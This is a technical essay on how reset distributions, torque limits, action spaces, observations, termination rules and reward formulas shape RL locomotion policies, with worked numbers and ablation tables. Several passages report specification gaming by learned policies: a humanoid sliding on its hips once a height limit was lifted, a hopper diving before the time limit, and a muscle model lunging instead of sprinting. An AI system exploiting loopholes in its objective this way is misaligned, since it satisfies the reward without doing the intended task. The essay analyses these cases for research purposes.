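$$V^{*}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d^{*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)} \times G.$$

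The left side is how far the policy falls short of the best one. G is the largest improvement the gradient still indicates under the training starts, and training drives it towards zero. The fraction in the middle is the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. Its numerator is the share of discounted time the best policy spends in state s, and its denominator is how often training starts there.

In the 10-position chain, spreading the starts evenly gives μ = 0.1 at every position, so the coefficient is at most 10. Always starting at the left gives μ = 0 at positions that the best policy has to cross, so the coefficient is infinite. A tiny G then doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal policy, because the gradient can also vanish when the policy never gets near the reward. For the simplest gradient method that Agarwal and colleagues study, doubling the coefficient also quadruples the bound on the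 number of updates.

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the mismatch is at most the number of states when starts are spread evenly across them. This bound is small for a short chain but too large to be of much use for a robot. Dividing each of HalfCheetah's 17 observed quantities into ten bands already produces $10^{17}$ states, most of which no useful gait passes through.

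Kakade and Langford therefore suggest choosing μ from prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go. Agarwal and colleagues note that a bounded coefficient would require starting states constructed with knowledge of the optimal policy. The most helpful reset distribution thus already contains some information about a good policy. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2016) provides this information explicitly by starting each episode at a random point along the reference motion that the simulated animal is supposed to imitate.

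Other starting states take less obvious engineering. Park and colleagues point out that randomly perturbing a quadruped's pose on rough ground would often put its feet inside the terrain. Engineers instead start the robot on a small flat patch and let it walk off. To train a humanoid to get up, they drop it from a height and use the pose it lands in as the starting state.

Good coverage is only a partial remedy. Natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient, has a guarantee without the mismatch term when the gradients are exact and each state has its own parameters, but the term can return with a limited network. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that if the policy class may not contain the best policy, a learner can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length, even with well-spread resets.

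*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) extends this to classes that do contain the best policy. In its construction, no policy visits any state more than four times as often as the resets do. Yet average rewards look the same until the learner guesses a long sequence of actions exactly, so it can't learn from partial success. A stronger condition, under which the resets also cover the possible results of every single action, reduces the exponent in the sample complexity from the episode length H to √H. For 100 steps, ignoring constants, this reduces $2^{100}$ to $2^{10}$. These worst-case results limit the guarantees that can be proved about resets, but they don't predict that Hopper will fail, because a walker with a speed reward gets useful feedback from a single clumsy step.

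### A torque limit as a price nobody can pay

If the policy requests a torque u, the simulator applies

$$\tau = \min\left(\max(u, -\tau_{\max}),\, \tau_{\max}\right).$$

A torque limit of $\tau_{\max}$ rules out any behaviour that needs more torque, however much reward it would earn. A designer could try to get the same result by subtracting a penalty M on every step where the torque exceeds the limit. If the other rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted return from those rewards is at most 100, so any M above 100 makes it optimal to respect the limit. If the designer doesn't know how large the rewards can get, no finite M is certain to be enough, and in this sense the torque limit is equivalent to an unbounded penalty.

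The ordinary torque penalties in locomotion rewards are much weaker than a torque limit. If the penalty is 0.1 per newton-metre of excess, going 10 newton-metres over subtracts 1 from the reward, and the best policy does so whenever it gains more than 1 in reward elsewhere. A penalty also requires the learner to try excessive torques and discover that they reduce its total reward, whereas the limit removes them from the search.

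The limit can therefore favor some styles of movement over others. Reda and colleagues say that high limits tend to produce unnatural movement, while low ones make it harder to discover an efficient gait. They suggest starting training with high limits and then lowering them.

### Standing as the default

With PD targets, designers often centre the action on a standing pose. The torque at a joint is then

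$$\tau = k_p\left(q_{\text{stand}} + \sigma a - q\right) - k_d\,\dot q,$$

where a is the policy's output, between −1 and 1, and σ sets how far it can move the target. Take a knee with a stiffness $k_p$ of 50 newton-metres per radian and σ = 0.5. If the policy outputs zero and the knee is at rest 0.1 radian from its standing angle, the controller pushes it back with 5 newton-metres. Under a steady load of 10 newton-metres, the knee sags by 0.2 radian and holds there.

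An untrained network usually produces outputs near zero, so a four-legged robot with this action space can roughly stand before it has learned anything. A biped may still topple with its joints locked. If the actions are torques, zero output leaves the joints limp and the body collapses. Peng and van de Panne also describe velocity targets, with $\tau = k_d(\hat v - \dot q)$, where $\hat v$ is the desired joint velocity. Zero then brakes the joint, which slows the collapse but doesn't return the joint to any pose.

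This default interacts with the survival bonus. Reda and colleagues observe that a policy can easily learn a constant set of PD targets that holds a standing posture and collects the bonus, so learning can get stuck at standing still. For Walker2D, they got around this problem, which came from the action space and the reward, by changing the resets. They trained first from more varied starting poses and only later from the usual narrow ones.

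Whether PD control also changes the optimum depends on the range of the targets. With unlimited targets, the policy could solve the equation for a and obtain any torque it wanted at the moment it chose an action, so the action space would mainly change how torques are specified. With σ = 0.5, a knee at rest in the standing pose can get at most 25 newton-metres, even if its motor could deliver 80. At rest half a radian from standing, it can get no torque that pushes it further out. The target range therefore acts as a soft limit on posture that does not appear in the reward. Park and colleagues describe low-level controllers in general as projections onto "a strict subset of the space of possible torque commands".

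Direct torque control has the fewest actuator parameters to choose. Peng and van de Panne count none beyond the torque limits that all their action spaces share. PD control adds a stiffness and a damping value for each joint, and their muscle models have up to 282 parameters.

### Holding each action for several steps

*Action repeat*, the number k of physics steps for which the simulator holds each action, also constrains the policy. A fully informed policy that chooses an action at every physics step can copy any policy that chooses only every k steps. If reward and discounting run on simulated time, holding actions for more than one step therefore cannot raise the best achievable return.

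Holding each action for several physics steps can make the search easier. Suppose an untrained policy pushes the body randomly forwards or backwards, with one unit of impulse per step. Over 100 steps, independent pushes mostly cancel and leave a typical net impulse of 10 units. If the policy holds each push for four steps, it makes 25 pushes of four units each, and the typical net impulse is 20 units. Longer repeats produce larger random movements, but they also make the policy slower to react.

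Designers usually apply the discount once per decision, so the action repeat also changes how much simulated time the discount covers. At γ = 0.99, the weights on future rewards are equivalent in total to 100 undiscounted decisions, or 0.8 seconds of movement for Hopper and 5 seconds for HalfCheetah. Doubling Hopper's action repeat without adjusting γ would double the simulated time over which reward lost to a fall counts. It would also double the duration of a 1,000-step episode, which changes the score.

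### What the policy cannot see

A policy without memory must respond identically to two states that give the same observation. Leaving a variable out of the observation therefore prevents any behaviour that depends on it, unless the policy can infer it from the others.

Absolute position, which Hopper's default observations exclude, is the standard example. If x is the distance along the track and z is everything else about the body, removing x from the observation imposes

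$$\pi(a \mid x, z) = \pi(a \mid x + c, z) \quad \text{for every shift } c.$$

Leaving the position x out of the observations makes the policy symmetric under shifts along the track. On endless flat ground with a reward for speed, the physics and the reward already have this symmetry, so some optimal policy ignores x. Omitting x therefore does not reduce the best achievable reward, and the learner does not have to discover how to walk separately at each position. If there is a ditch at 10 metres, however, the best policy would jump there, and omitting x is a handicap unless the policy has some view of the ditch.

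The observations in the ANYmal task that Park and colleagues examine include joint readings, as well as velocities and the direction of gravity measured relative to the robot's trunk. These show how the robot leans and moves, but not where it is or which compass direction it faces. The inputs that Reda and colleagues list for the PyBullet tasks instead include the robot's angle to a target 1,000 units ahead, so the policy can detect and correct a drift off course.

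Memory weakens such constraints. A policy that remembers its past speeds can add them up to estimate how far it has travelled. In the two-state task from Singh and colleagues, alternating between the actions makes up for not seeing the state. Without a clock, a memoryless policy cannot time its behaviour. The hopper that learned to dive just before the time limit could do so because it observed how much time remained.

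### What an extra input supplies

Adding a variable to the observation can help by giving the policy information it could not otherwise have, which can raise the best achievable return. It can also help by restating known information in a form that is easier to learn from, which affects only the search for a good policy.

Terrain heights ahead of the body give a policy new information, so it can lift a foot before reaching a step instead of discovering the step when the foot hits it. No reward term can make up for leaving them out. Foot-contact flags are mostly a convenience on flat ground, where a policy that knows its height and joint angles could in principle work out which feet are touching the floor. On uneven ground, the flags add information that the pose alone doesn't provide. Reda and colleagues note that PyBullet's tasks include such flags and MuJoCo's don't. They also tried adding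 the positions of the joints in space, which duplicate the information in the joint angles but spare the network from learning the trigonometry.

A *gait clock* gives the policy a rhythm. The designer picks a stride period T and supplies the sine and cosine of

$$\phi = \frac{2\pi t}{T}.$$

A network can then produce a stepping motion by making its outputs follow the sine, without having to derive a rhythm from the state of the legs. Reda and colleagues argue that the phase adds no information for a steady gait, since the joint angles and velocities already show where in the stride the body is. The choice of T still builds in an expectation about how fast the legs should cycle. Networks can ignore the phase and often do, so Reda and colleagues fed it into every layer.

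A clock input is closer to a necessity in imitation tasks, because the reward compares the body with a reference pose that changes over time. The same posture can score well at one moment and badly at the next. Peng and van de Panne gave the policy the current target pose and velocity, and found that a single phase variable worked about as well.

### Roles and nearest replacements

Some of these choices can be replaced exactly by a change to the reward, as when a penalty replaces a torque limit. An omitted observation cannot, because an ordinary reward is computed from one step at a time and so cannot depend on how the policy's actions in two different places compare. The table includes termination and time limits for comparison.

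| Choice | Role | Closest reward term or constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | Optimum, search and score | One-off penalty equal to the future reward lost |
| Time limit, with bootstrapping | Search and score | None needed |
| Time limit treated as a fall | Optimum, search and score | Heavier discounting of the future |
| Reset distribution, with full observation and an unrestricted policy | Search and score | Bonus for visiting rarely seen states |
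| Reset distribution, with a limited network or partial observation | Optimum, search and score | Explicit weights on performance in each situation |
| Torque limit | Optimum and search | Unbounded penalty on torque above the limit |
| PD targets centred on standing | Search, and the optimum if the target range is tight | Penalty for leaving the standing pose, plus a torque limit that varies with posture |
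| Action repeat | Optimum and search, and the score if limits count decisions | Prohibitive penalty for changing the action within a block, plus an adjusted discount |
| Omitted variable, such as absolute position | Search, and the optimum if the variable matters | Constraint that the policy act alike wherever only that variable differs |
| Gait clock | Mainly search, and the optimum if the reward depends on phase | Reward for stepping at the chosen period |
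| Terrain heights | Optimum and search | None, because a reward cannot supply the missing information |
| Foot contacts | Search, and the optimum on uneven ground | Reward for a chosen contact pattern, which guides stepping but does not replace sensing |

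## What the published "simple reward" results specified

Before 2017, designers of walking controllers usually adjusted the reward by hand until the gait looked right. The results were brittle, and a slight change to the reward could produce an unexpected movement. Heess and colleagues proposed keeping the reward simple and varying the terrain instead. Varied terrain should favour robust gaits, because a gait that exploits a quirk of one setting will probably fail in others. A mix of easy and hard obstacles should also act as a curriculum, in which a body can learn to clear low hurdles before high ones.

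"Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments" trained a planar walker with 6 motorised joints, a quadruped with 8, and a humanoid with 21. A program generated a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, hills, slalom walls or platforms hanging above the ground. Each body was rewarded mainly for forward speed, with no reward term for any obstacle. By the end of training, the walker jumped over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and crouched under platforms. The quadruped climbed over some obstacles and walked around others, and the humanoid jumped across gaps and ran through slalom courses.

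### The three reward formulas

The appendix gives the planar walker's reward at each step as

$$r = 10\,v_x + 0.5\,n_z - |\Delta_h - 1.2| - 10\,I[\Delta_h < 0.3] - 0.1\,\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

- $10\,v_x$ gives 10 points for each metre per second of forward speed.
- $0.5\,n_z$ rewards an upright torso. The quantity $n_z$ runs from 1 (upright) to −1 (upside down), so turning over loses 1 point.
- $|\Delta_h - 1.2|$ subtracts a point for every metre by which the torso's height above the feet, $\Delta_h$, differs from 1.2 metres.
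- $10\,I[\Delta_h < 0.3]$ subtracts a further 10 points when the torso is less than 0.3 metres above the feet.
- $0.1\,\lVert u\rVert^2$ penalises effort, where $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared motor commands. If each command lies between −1 and 1, six motors at full effort lose 0.6 points.

Three of the five terms concern posture, but two of them are small next to the speed term. Lowering the torso by half a metre reduces the reward only as much as slowing down by 0.05 metres per second. The third, the collapse penalty, reduces it as much as slowing down by 1 metre per second.

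The quadruped's formula is shorter:

$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

Again, turning upside down lowers the reward by as much as slowing down by 0.1 metres per second. The main text also mentions a penalty for straying from the centre of the track, but this formula lacks it, so it is unclear whether the quadruped trained with that penalty.

The humanoid's reward is

$$r = \min(v_x, v_{\max}) - 0.005\,(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2 + 0.02.$$

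The cap $v_{\max}$ was usually 4 metres per second, and running faster lowers the reward. The second term is a small penalty on forward and sideways speed, equal to 0.08 when running straight ahead at 4 metres per second. The third penalises the distance $y$ from the centre line, by 0.05 at one metre and 0.45 at three. The fourth penalises effort, and the final 0.02 is a survival bonus.

Unlike the other two, this formula has no posture term. Running upright and sliding on one's back at the same speed earn the same reward, apart from any difference in effort. The humanoid's upright posture therefore has to come from the physics or from something outside the reward.

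### What the formulas leave out

Heess and colleagues tried two termination rules for the humanoid. One ended the episode when the distance between the head and the feet fell below 0.9 metres, and the other when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. They give no numerical limits for the other bodies, though they say episodes on the flat benchmark ended when the walker fell.

The walker's observations include the terrain height at 50 points, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead, and a separate set of heights for platforms. The quadruped and humanoid receive a grid of heights that extends 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to each side. At 4 metres per second, the humanoid detects a gap 1.4 seconds before reaching it.

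All three bodies sense their joint angles and velocities. The quadruped and humanoid also have a velocity sensor, an accelerometer, a gyroscope and contact sensors on the feet and legs, and the humanoid senses torque in its lower limbs. The policy network processes body and terrain information in separate parts, which made learning much faster than with a plain network.

The actions are torques, which build in less about the desired behaviour than PD targets centred on a standing pose would. The claim that the task is lightly specified therefore holds up well for the action space.

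Some courses also became harder along their length. In one experiment, one walker trained on hurdles that grew gradually taller, and another on high and low hurdles in random order. The walker on the graded course improved faster, on both easy and hard test courses. The comparison used a representative policy from each condition, so it shows little about how much the benefit varies between training runs. Heess and colleagues give the same explanation as for the chain with a distant goal: the walker has to clear an obstacle by chance before it can learn from the reward, and that almost never happens if every hurdle is tall.

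The paper does not report the discount factor or how the starting poses were chosen. It does describe dividing the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which does not change the ranking of behaviours.

### What a fall costs the humanoid

A humanoid running straight down the centre of the track at 4 metres per second earns

$$4 - 0.005 \times 16 + 0.02 = 3.94$$

per step before the effort penalty. At an assumed discount factor of 0.99, a fall forfeits 0.99 × 3.94 / 0.01, or about 390. The survival bonus contributes only 2 of this. Even with all 21 motors at full effort, again assuming commands between −1 and 1, the loss would be nearly 350.

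Heess and colleagues explain that in their flat benchmark task, a constant reward and termination together encourage the humanoid not to fall. With the coefficients in the appendix, however, the constant is small compared with the speed reward that a running humanoid would lose by falling.

At the start of training, before the humanoid has begun to move forward, the termination rule creates little incentive to stand. A humanoid that stands still earns 0.02 minus its effort penalty, and this total is negative once the squared commands sum to more than 1. With 21 motors, that happens at an average command of about 0.22. Above that level, standing is worse than falling, because a fallen body gets zero from then on. The incentive to stay upright grows with forward speed.

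The 1.1-metre head rule excludes crawling on hands and knees, rolling, sliding on the hips, and walking in a very deep crouch. It also excludes diving over a hurdle and rolling on landing, even if the humanoid would be running again a second later. The head-to-feet rule restricts the shape of the body, excluding deep squats and jumps in which the knees come up and the feet approach the head. If the distance is measured in a straight line, a humanoid could lie flat with its legs stretched out and still satisfy this rule.

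A crawl at 1 metre per second would earn about 1 point per step, or a return of about 100 if the episode never ended. A run at 4 metres per second returns about 394, so running would score higher even without the head rule. The rule may still matter a great deal for the search, because a learner that discovers crawling first could converge on it. But because of the speed cap, any movement that reaches 4 metres per second, including a slide, earns the same speed reward as running, so whichever takes less effort would score higher.

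Such a slide is physically possible, at least in a related task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unintended solutions found by AI systems, describes how Batra and colleagues removed the minimum torso height for a simulated humanoid and searched for gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground almost all the time. The humanoid immediately fell over and propelled itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air.

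This result shows that the usual height limit excludes a working way of moving. It doesn't show that sliding would beat running, because their algorithm collects many different gaits instead of looking only for the fastest. *AI Finds A Way* also gives the ordinary reasons for the limit. It saves computation, and it keeps the penalties a fallen body collects while thrashing from obscuring the value of the good steps before the fall.

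Heess and colleagues acknowledge that the humanoid results tended to be sensitive to the algorithm, exploration strategy, reward function, termination condition and initial network weights. Different random seeds produced noticeably different gaits under the same settings, some of them "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". For each terrain they obtained several agents that performed well and looked good. They don't report results separately for the two termination rules, so the size of the effect of changing the rule is unknown.

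### The same reward on different terrain

The best defence of the "simple reward" claim is that Heess and colleagues elicited different behaviours from a body by changing the terrain, not the reward. The walker that jumps hurdles and the walker that crouches under platforms have the same reward formula, so the formula, including any effect it has on posture, cannot explain why one jumps and the other crouches.

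If anything, the walker's reward discourages crouching and jumping. Crouching moves the torso away from the height the reward favours, and jumping takes effort, which the reward penalises. A walker that lowers its torso by half a metre to pass under a platform loses 0.5 points per step, but it earns 10 by moving at 1 metre per second. The platform makes crouching worthwhile because the alternative is to stop. A fall rule could not produce crouching either, since a rule against low postures can only make it harder.

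Heess and colleagues say the differences between the three formulas were the product of adapting earlier reward functions "rather than the result of careful tuning". They also do not claim that environmental variety will be sufficient on its own. On this reading, the paper compares two ways of getting a body to jump, a special reward term and a hurdle, and shows that the hurdle can work.

The defence succeeds for jumping, crouching and turning, but it doesn't extend to what the gaits have in common. The humanoid runs upright on every course, and comparing courses cannot show why, because the fall rule and the physics apply on all of them. The humanoid's case is also less clear than the walker's, because the paper does not specify which of the two termination rules produced which gaits.

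The terrain also specifies part of the behaviour. A designer who rewards progress on a track with gaps too wide to step over is effectively asking for a jump, without specifying how the body should take off or land. Other obstacles leave more freedom. The quadruped had to work out, without labels, which ones to climb and which to walk around.

These skills also depend on the terrain heights in the observations. Heess and colleagues never removed this information, so their experiments do not separate the effect of varied terrain from the effect of observing the terrain ahead.

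The rewards came from earlier work, which rules out extensive tuning for these particular courses, but earlier researchers may have already tuned them. Whoever chose it, the preferred torso height of 1.2 metres is a specific value that suits a particular body.

Another test compared walkers and quadrupeds trained on flat ground with ones trained on hurdles, under changes in friction, slope, motor strength and surface. Training on hurdles improved robustness in some of these conditions, including ones with no hurdles. This supports the original argument that varied ground weeds out fragile gaits, though again the results come from representative policies.

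### Later claims of minimal rewards

Later papers make related claims for real robots and models of the human body. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-legged robot trained to walk, trot and bounce at different speeds with a reward based on speed and energy use. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses what it calls a minimalist reward of fewer than ten terms, where comparable work often uses more than twenty. *Lambda-Hold Control* (Lee, Lee and Ahn, 2026) reports human-like sprinting in a muscle-driven model and describes its reward as only a forward-velocity term.

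The table sets out the main choices that accompanied each reward.

| | Fu and colleagues | Seo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Unitree A1, a four-legged robot | Unitree G1 and Booster T1, humanoid robots | Human model with 90 muscles and no arms |
| Reward terms | Target speed, straight travel, low energy use, survival | Commanded velocity, foot height, default pose, foot placement, survival, upright torso, smooth actions | Exponential of forward speed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with sideways speed |
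| Reward for staying up | 20 × target speed, every step | Constant, every step | No separate term, but standing still earns 1 per step |
| Early termination | Height below 0.28 m, roll above 0.4 rad or pitch above 0.2 rad | Ground contact by any part except the feet | Centre of mass below 0.5 m or head below 0.9 m |
| Actions | PD targets within 0.15 or 0.4 rad of standing, depending on the joint | PD targets, with bounds set from each joint's limits and default position | Thresholds for a stretch reflex, updated around foot contacts |
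| Training conditions | Uneven ground, varied friction and payload | Flat and rough ground, pushes, penalties that increase over time, left–right symmetry | Standing start |
| Discount factor | 0.998 per step | 0.97 per step | 0.99 per decision |

The survival bonus used by Fu and colleagues has a larger role than its place at the end of their formula suggests. Their speed term subtracts 20 points for each metre per second by which the robot misses its target $v^*$. For a robot that moves straight ahead at a speed between zero and the target, the speed term and the bonus add up to

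$$-20\,(v^* - v_x) + 20\,v^* = 20\,v_x.$$

The bonus turns a penalty for missing the target speed into a reward for moving. Standing still earns zero, the same as having fallen. Without the bonus, the reward would normally be negative, and falling early would be the best option. With it, trotting at the target of 0.9 metres per second earns 18 points per step before the energy penalty, so at the paper's discount factor a fall loses about 9,000 points of future reward.

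Fu and colleagues call energy minimisation and uneven ground the minimal ingredients, and tested this by removing each in turn. Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly. On flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unnatural and unstable gaits, even though the reward was unchanged. The second result is good evidence for Heess and colleagues' argument about terrain. The tests show that neither ingredient is enough without the other, but they don't show that the two are enough by themselves, because the posture limits and the narrow range of joint targets stayed in place throughout.

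Those limits are tight. The Froude numbers in the paper, which relate speed to leg length, imply a hip height of about 0.27 metres. If the simulator measures the robot's height at roughly the same point, a minimum of 0.28 metres leaves almost no room to crouch. The pitch limit is about 11 degrees, which discourages fast gaits that rock the trunk strongly forwards and backwards. At the highest speed, the robot galloped for a few seconds and then switched to a bounce in which all four feet landed at about the same time. The paper does not vary the pitch limit, so it is unclear whether the limit contributed to the switch.

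Seo and colleagues state more of the desired behavior in the reward formula itself, including a default pose, parallel feet and an upright torso. Their contact rule also excludes kneeling, crawling and catching a fall with a hand. Their discount factor makes this rule milder than it would be in the other two papers, because a fall forfeits at most about 32 steps' worth of reward, compared with 99 at a discount factor of 0.99. The penalties start small and grow as episodes get longer, so the reward early in training is simpler than the final one.

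One of their findings suggests that not every setting on such a list is necessary for the result. They introduced the joint-based action bounds to stabilise training, but once the rest of the method was in place, training also worked without any bounds.

With a short reward, the gait can also depend on the learning algorithm. *FastTD3* (2025), which introduced one of the two algorithms that Seo and colleagues use, reports notably different humanoid gaits from two algorithms trained on the same reward. Retuning the reward for the new algorithm, with stronger penalties, produced a smoother gait. The original reward was therefore sufficient for a good gait only with the algorithm it was tuned for.

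### One sprint reward, five controllers

The sprinting reward in *Lambda-Hold Control* is

$$r = e^{v_x} \cdot e^{-(v_z/0.1)^2},$$

where $v_x$ is forward speed and $v_z$ is sideways speed, both in metres per second. The description "a forward-velocity term alone" passes over the second factor, which is strict. Drifting sideways at 0.1 metres per second reduces the reward by 63%, and at 0.2 by 98%.

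The exponential also includes a survival bonus, since $e^0 = 1$ and a body that stands still earns 1 per step. At the model's top speed of 4.7 metres per second, each step earns about 110. Falling at that speed forfeits reward equivalent to 99 future decisions, or about 12 gait cycles of sprinting at eight decisions per cycle.

Lee and colleagues trained five controllers on this same reward, body and fall rule. In the simplest one, the policy sets the excitation of all 90 muscles directly, 100 times a second. It learned to take one or two steps, kick hard against the ground and dive forward. This is understandable, because a lunge at 3 metres per second that lasts 0.3 seconds earns a discounted return of about 520, whereas standing still for ever earns 100. Sprinting would earn far more than either, but the policy never learned to sprint.

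In the successful controller, the policy chooses a threshold length $\lambda$ for each muscle, and a simulated stretch reflex does the rest. The excitation is

$$e = 50\,(\ell - \lambda) + 0.1\,\max(0, v),$$

limited to between 0 and 1, where $\ell$ is the muscle's length relative to its optimum and $v$ is the speed at which it is lengthening. A muscle stretched 2% of its optimal length beyond the threshold is fully excited. The policy updates the thresholds when a foot lands or leaves the ground and usually once in between, while the reflex keeps responding.

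The reflex controller learned a symmetric sprint and reached roughly 4 metres per second within about an hour of training. Two other controllers help to explain why it did better than the plainest one. The first set muscle excitations directly but held them constant between the same decision points. Its return was about ten times the plainest controller's but less than a tenth of the reflex controller's. The second, which used a different exploration method and learning algorithm, reached 2.6 metres per second with an asymmetric gait and a trunk that leaned far forward. A controller that combined muscles into fixed groups ended in the same dive as the plainest.

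The design resembles the terrain comparison but varies the action space instead of the obstacles. Since the reward and fall rule were the same in every case, neither can explain why the reflex controller sprints and the plain one dives. Lee and colleagues present the reflex as the paper's main contribution and argue that it belongs in a model of human movement because human muscles work in a similar way. That is a reasonable defence of the choice, but the title's "minimal task reward" describes only one part of the specification, since the same reward with another standard set of actions produces a dive.

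The starting states also affected training. When every episode began from a stand, the policy repeatedly lost its fast sprint late in training and had to relearn it. This stopped in an additional experiment where some episodes began from states saved during earlier successful sprints.

Lee and colleagues chose sprinting because its goal is uncontroversial, whereas any reward for walking rests on a debatable assumption about what people optimise. Work on muscle-driven walking supports this. Milosevic and colleagues describe a walking reward by Schumacher and colleagues with only three components: forward velocity, effort and "pain". Its weights came from an extensive search for the values that best matched human gait. The formula is short, but its coefficients contain a good deal of information about the desired gait, which a count of its terms would miss.

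### Gaits written into the action space

Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) provide the clearest case of moving a specification out of the reward. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, they trained one policy to move a four-legged robot over slopes, stairs and gaps with 11 gaits, including trot, pace and gallop. They call the reward minimal because no term enforces a gait, body height or foot clearance.

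The gait comes from the action space instead. Each leg has an oscillator, whose phase $\theta_i$ determines where the foot is in its stepping cycle. The phase changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i - \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j \sin(\phi_{ij} + \theta_i - \theta_j).$$

The policy sets the frequency $\omega_i$ and influences the amplitude $r_j$. The designer fixes the coupling strength $w_{ij}$ and the offsets $\phi_{ij}$, which specify how far apart the legs should be in their cycles. The sum speeds up or slows down each leg until these offsets hold. For a pace, the designer sets the left and right legs half a cycle apart. The policy also directly sets the body height (within 0.18–0.35 metres) and the foot clearance (within 0.02–0.12 metres).

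Bellegarda and Ijspeert say that they impose the gait and do not learn it, so the description "no style rewards" is accurate. But their result is not evidence that gaits need little specification. When they removed the coupling and kept the reward, the policy formed its own gait, but the best prescribed gait outperformed it in most conditions.

They also trained the robot to walk on two legs by adding what they call a single reward term for body pitch. To walk on its front legs, the robot learned to tip into a handstand from its normal stance. To walk on its rear legs, it began training already upright, so that result needed a new reset distribution as well as the new term. In both cases they also adjusted the existing velocity and stability terms to suit the new orientation.

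*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) also aims to remove gait rewards, but lists the other parts of the specification by function. Its reward tracks a commanded velocity and penalises mechanical power. Separately, it sets limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes in action and body tilt, and violating them can end the reward with some probability. Removing those limits while keeping the reward raised the violation rate on the worst-affected joint and limit from 0.5% to 53.4% of steps. The policy was still optimising velocity and energy, but with movements that a real robot's motors could not safely perform.

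## Ablations of whole training environments

Published specifications list the choices that accompanied a reward but don't show how much the result depended on each. An *ablation* can measure this by removing or changing one component, training again and comparing the scores. Most papers ablate only a few parts of their own method. Two studies each varied many parts of the training environment within a single framework, one with simulated bodies in PyBullet and the other with robots in Isaac Gym.

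### The two designs

Reda and colleagues started from the default PyBullet tasks and changed one setting at a time. They trained with TD3, an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning it stores past experience and reuses it many times. They ran each experiment 10 times, using the same set of random seeds for every experiment, and averaged the results.

Park and colleagues used three Isaac Gym tasks: AllegroHand, in which a robot hand turns an object towards a goal; Humanoid, a running task; and ANYmal, in which a four-legged robot follows velocity commands. For each component of a task, they compared the version engineers had designed ("shaped") with a replacement that needs little or no engineering ("unshaped").

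| Component | Shaped version | Unshaped version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Extra terms that guide learning | The true objective alone |
| Actions | Smoothed joint targets (AllegroHand), PD targets (ANYmal), scaled torques (Humanoid) | The policy's raw output, applied as torque |
| Observations | Selected and rescaled quantities | The entire simulator state |
| Termination | Dropped object, low torso, or ground contact by any part except the feet | Time limit only |
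| Starting states and goals | Varied | One of each |

They trained a policy with every component shaped, then replaced one component at a time and retrained. They scored all the policies in the same fully unshaped environment, which avoids an ambiguity of ordinary benchmarks, where deleting a termination rule also changes how the return is counted. The policies presumably shared the test's reward, starting state, goal and time limit but kept their own observations and actions, because a policy can only run with the kind of inputs and outputs it was trained on.

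The table gives the scores, with the percentage change from the fully shaped version where the scores are positive.

| Component replaced | AllegroHand | Humanoid | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Reward | 0 (−100%) | 5,237 (−31%) | −2,789 |
| Actions | 21,530 (−44%) | 67 (−99%) | −2,499 |
| Observations | 2,114 (−95%) | 0 (−100%) | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 (−100%) | 705 (−91%) | −43 |
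| Varied starting states | 0 (−100%) | 5,735 (−24%) | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 (+264%) | not tested | −2,516 |

For Humanoid, replacing the shaped reward lowered the score by less than a third, while replacing the actions, the observations or the termination rule lowered it by more than 90%. On its face, this is strong evidence that most of the important engineering is outside the reward.

Each percentage measures the loss from removing one component while the others stay in place, so the percentages can't be read as shares of the total performance. Humanoid's five losses, for example, add up to 345%. Each loss also depends on how crude the replacement is. A milder alternative to the raw simulator state might have caused a loss well below 100%.

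The paper gives one number per table cell, without the number of training runs or any measure of spread. *Towards Scalable Robot Learning without Physical Robots* (Park, 2025), the first author's master's thesis, reprints the same numbers and also leaves out this information. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern of large losses, but any one of the zeros could come from a single failed run.

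### Starting poses and terrain

Reda and colleagues widened PyBullet's narrow default range of starting joint angles to a fraction κ of each joint's full physical range. They label the default κ = 0. At each width they tested two policies, one trained on the same range of starts as the test and one trained on the default range.

| Body | κ in the test | Trained on the same starts | Trained on narrow starts |
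|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0 | 3,422.26 | same policy |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139.38 | 1,647.18 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,808.28 | same policy |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,001.52 | 2,117.88 |
| Hopper | 0 | 2,300.24 | same policy |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,622.55 | 1,286.58 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,357.53 | 761.47 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995.27 | 396.90 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 528.76 | 325.70 |
| Hopper | 1 | 528.76 | 325.70 |
| Walker2D | 0 | 2,459.30 | same policy |
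| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,358.83 | 644.02 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,792.50 | 199.11 |
| Walker2D | 0.6 | 1,497.13 | 131.47 |
| Walker2D | 0.7 | 1,255.69 | 60.60 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 584.91 | 9.78 |

Walker2D shows the largest effect. On the broadest starts, a policy trained on narrow starts scores 9.78, while one trained on broad starts scores 584.91, about 60 times as much. Even at κ = 0.3, the narrowly trained walker loses 74% of its usual score. A walker trained at that width scores only 4% below the default result, so most of those starts are recoverable and the narrow policy never learned to recover from them.

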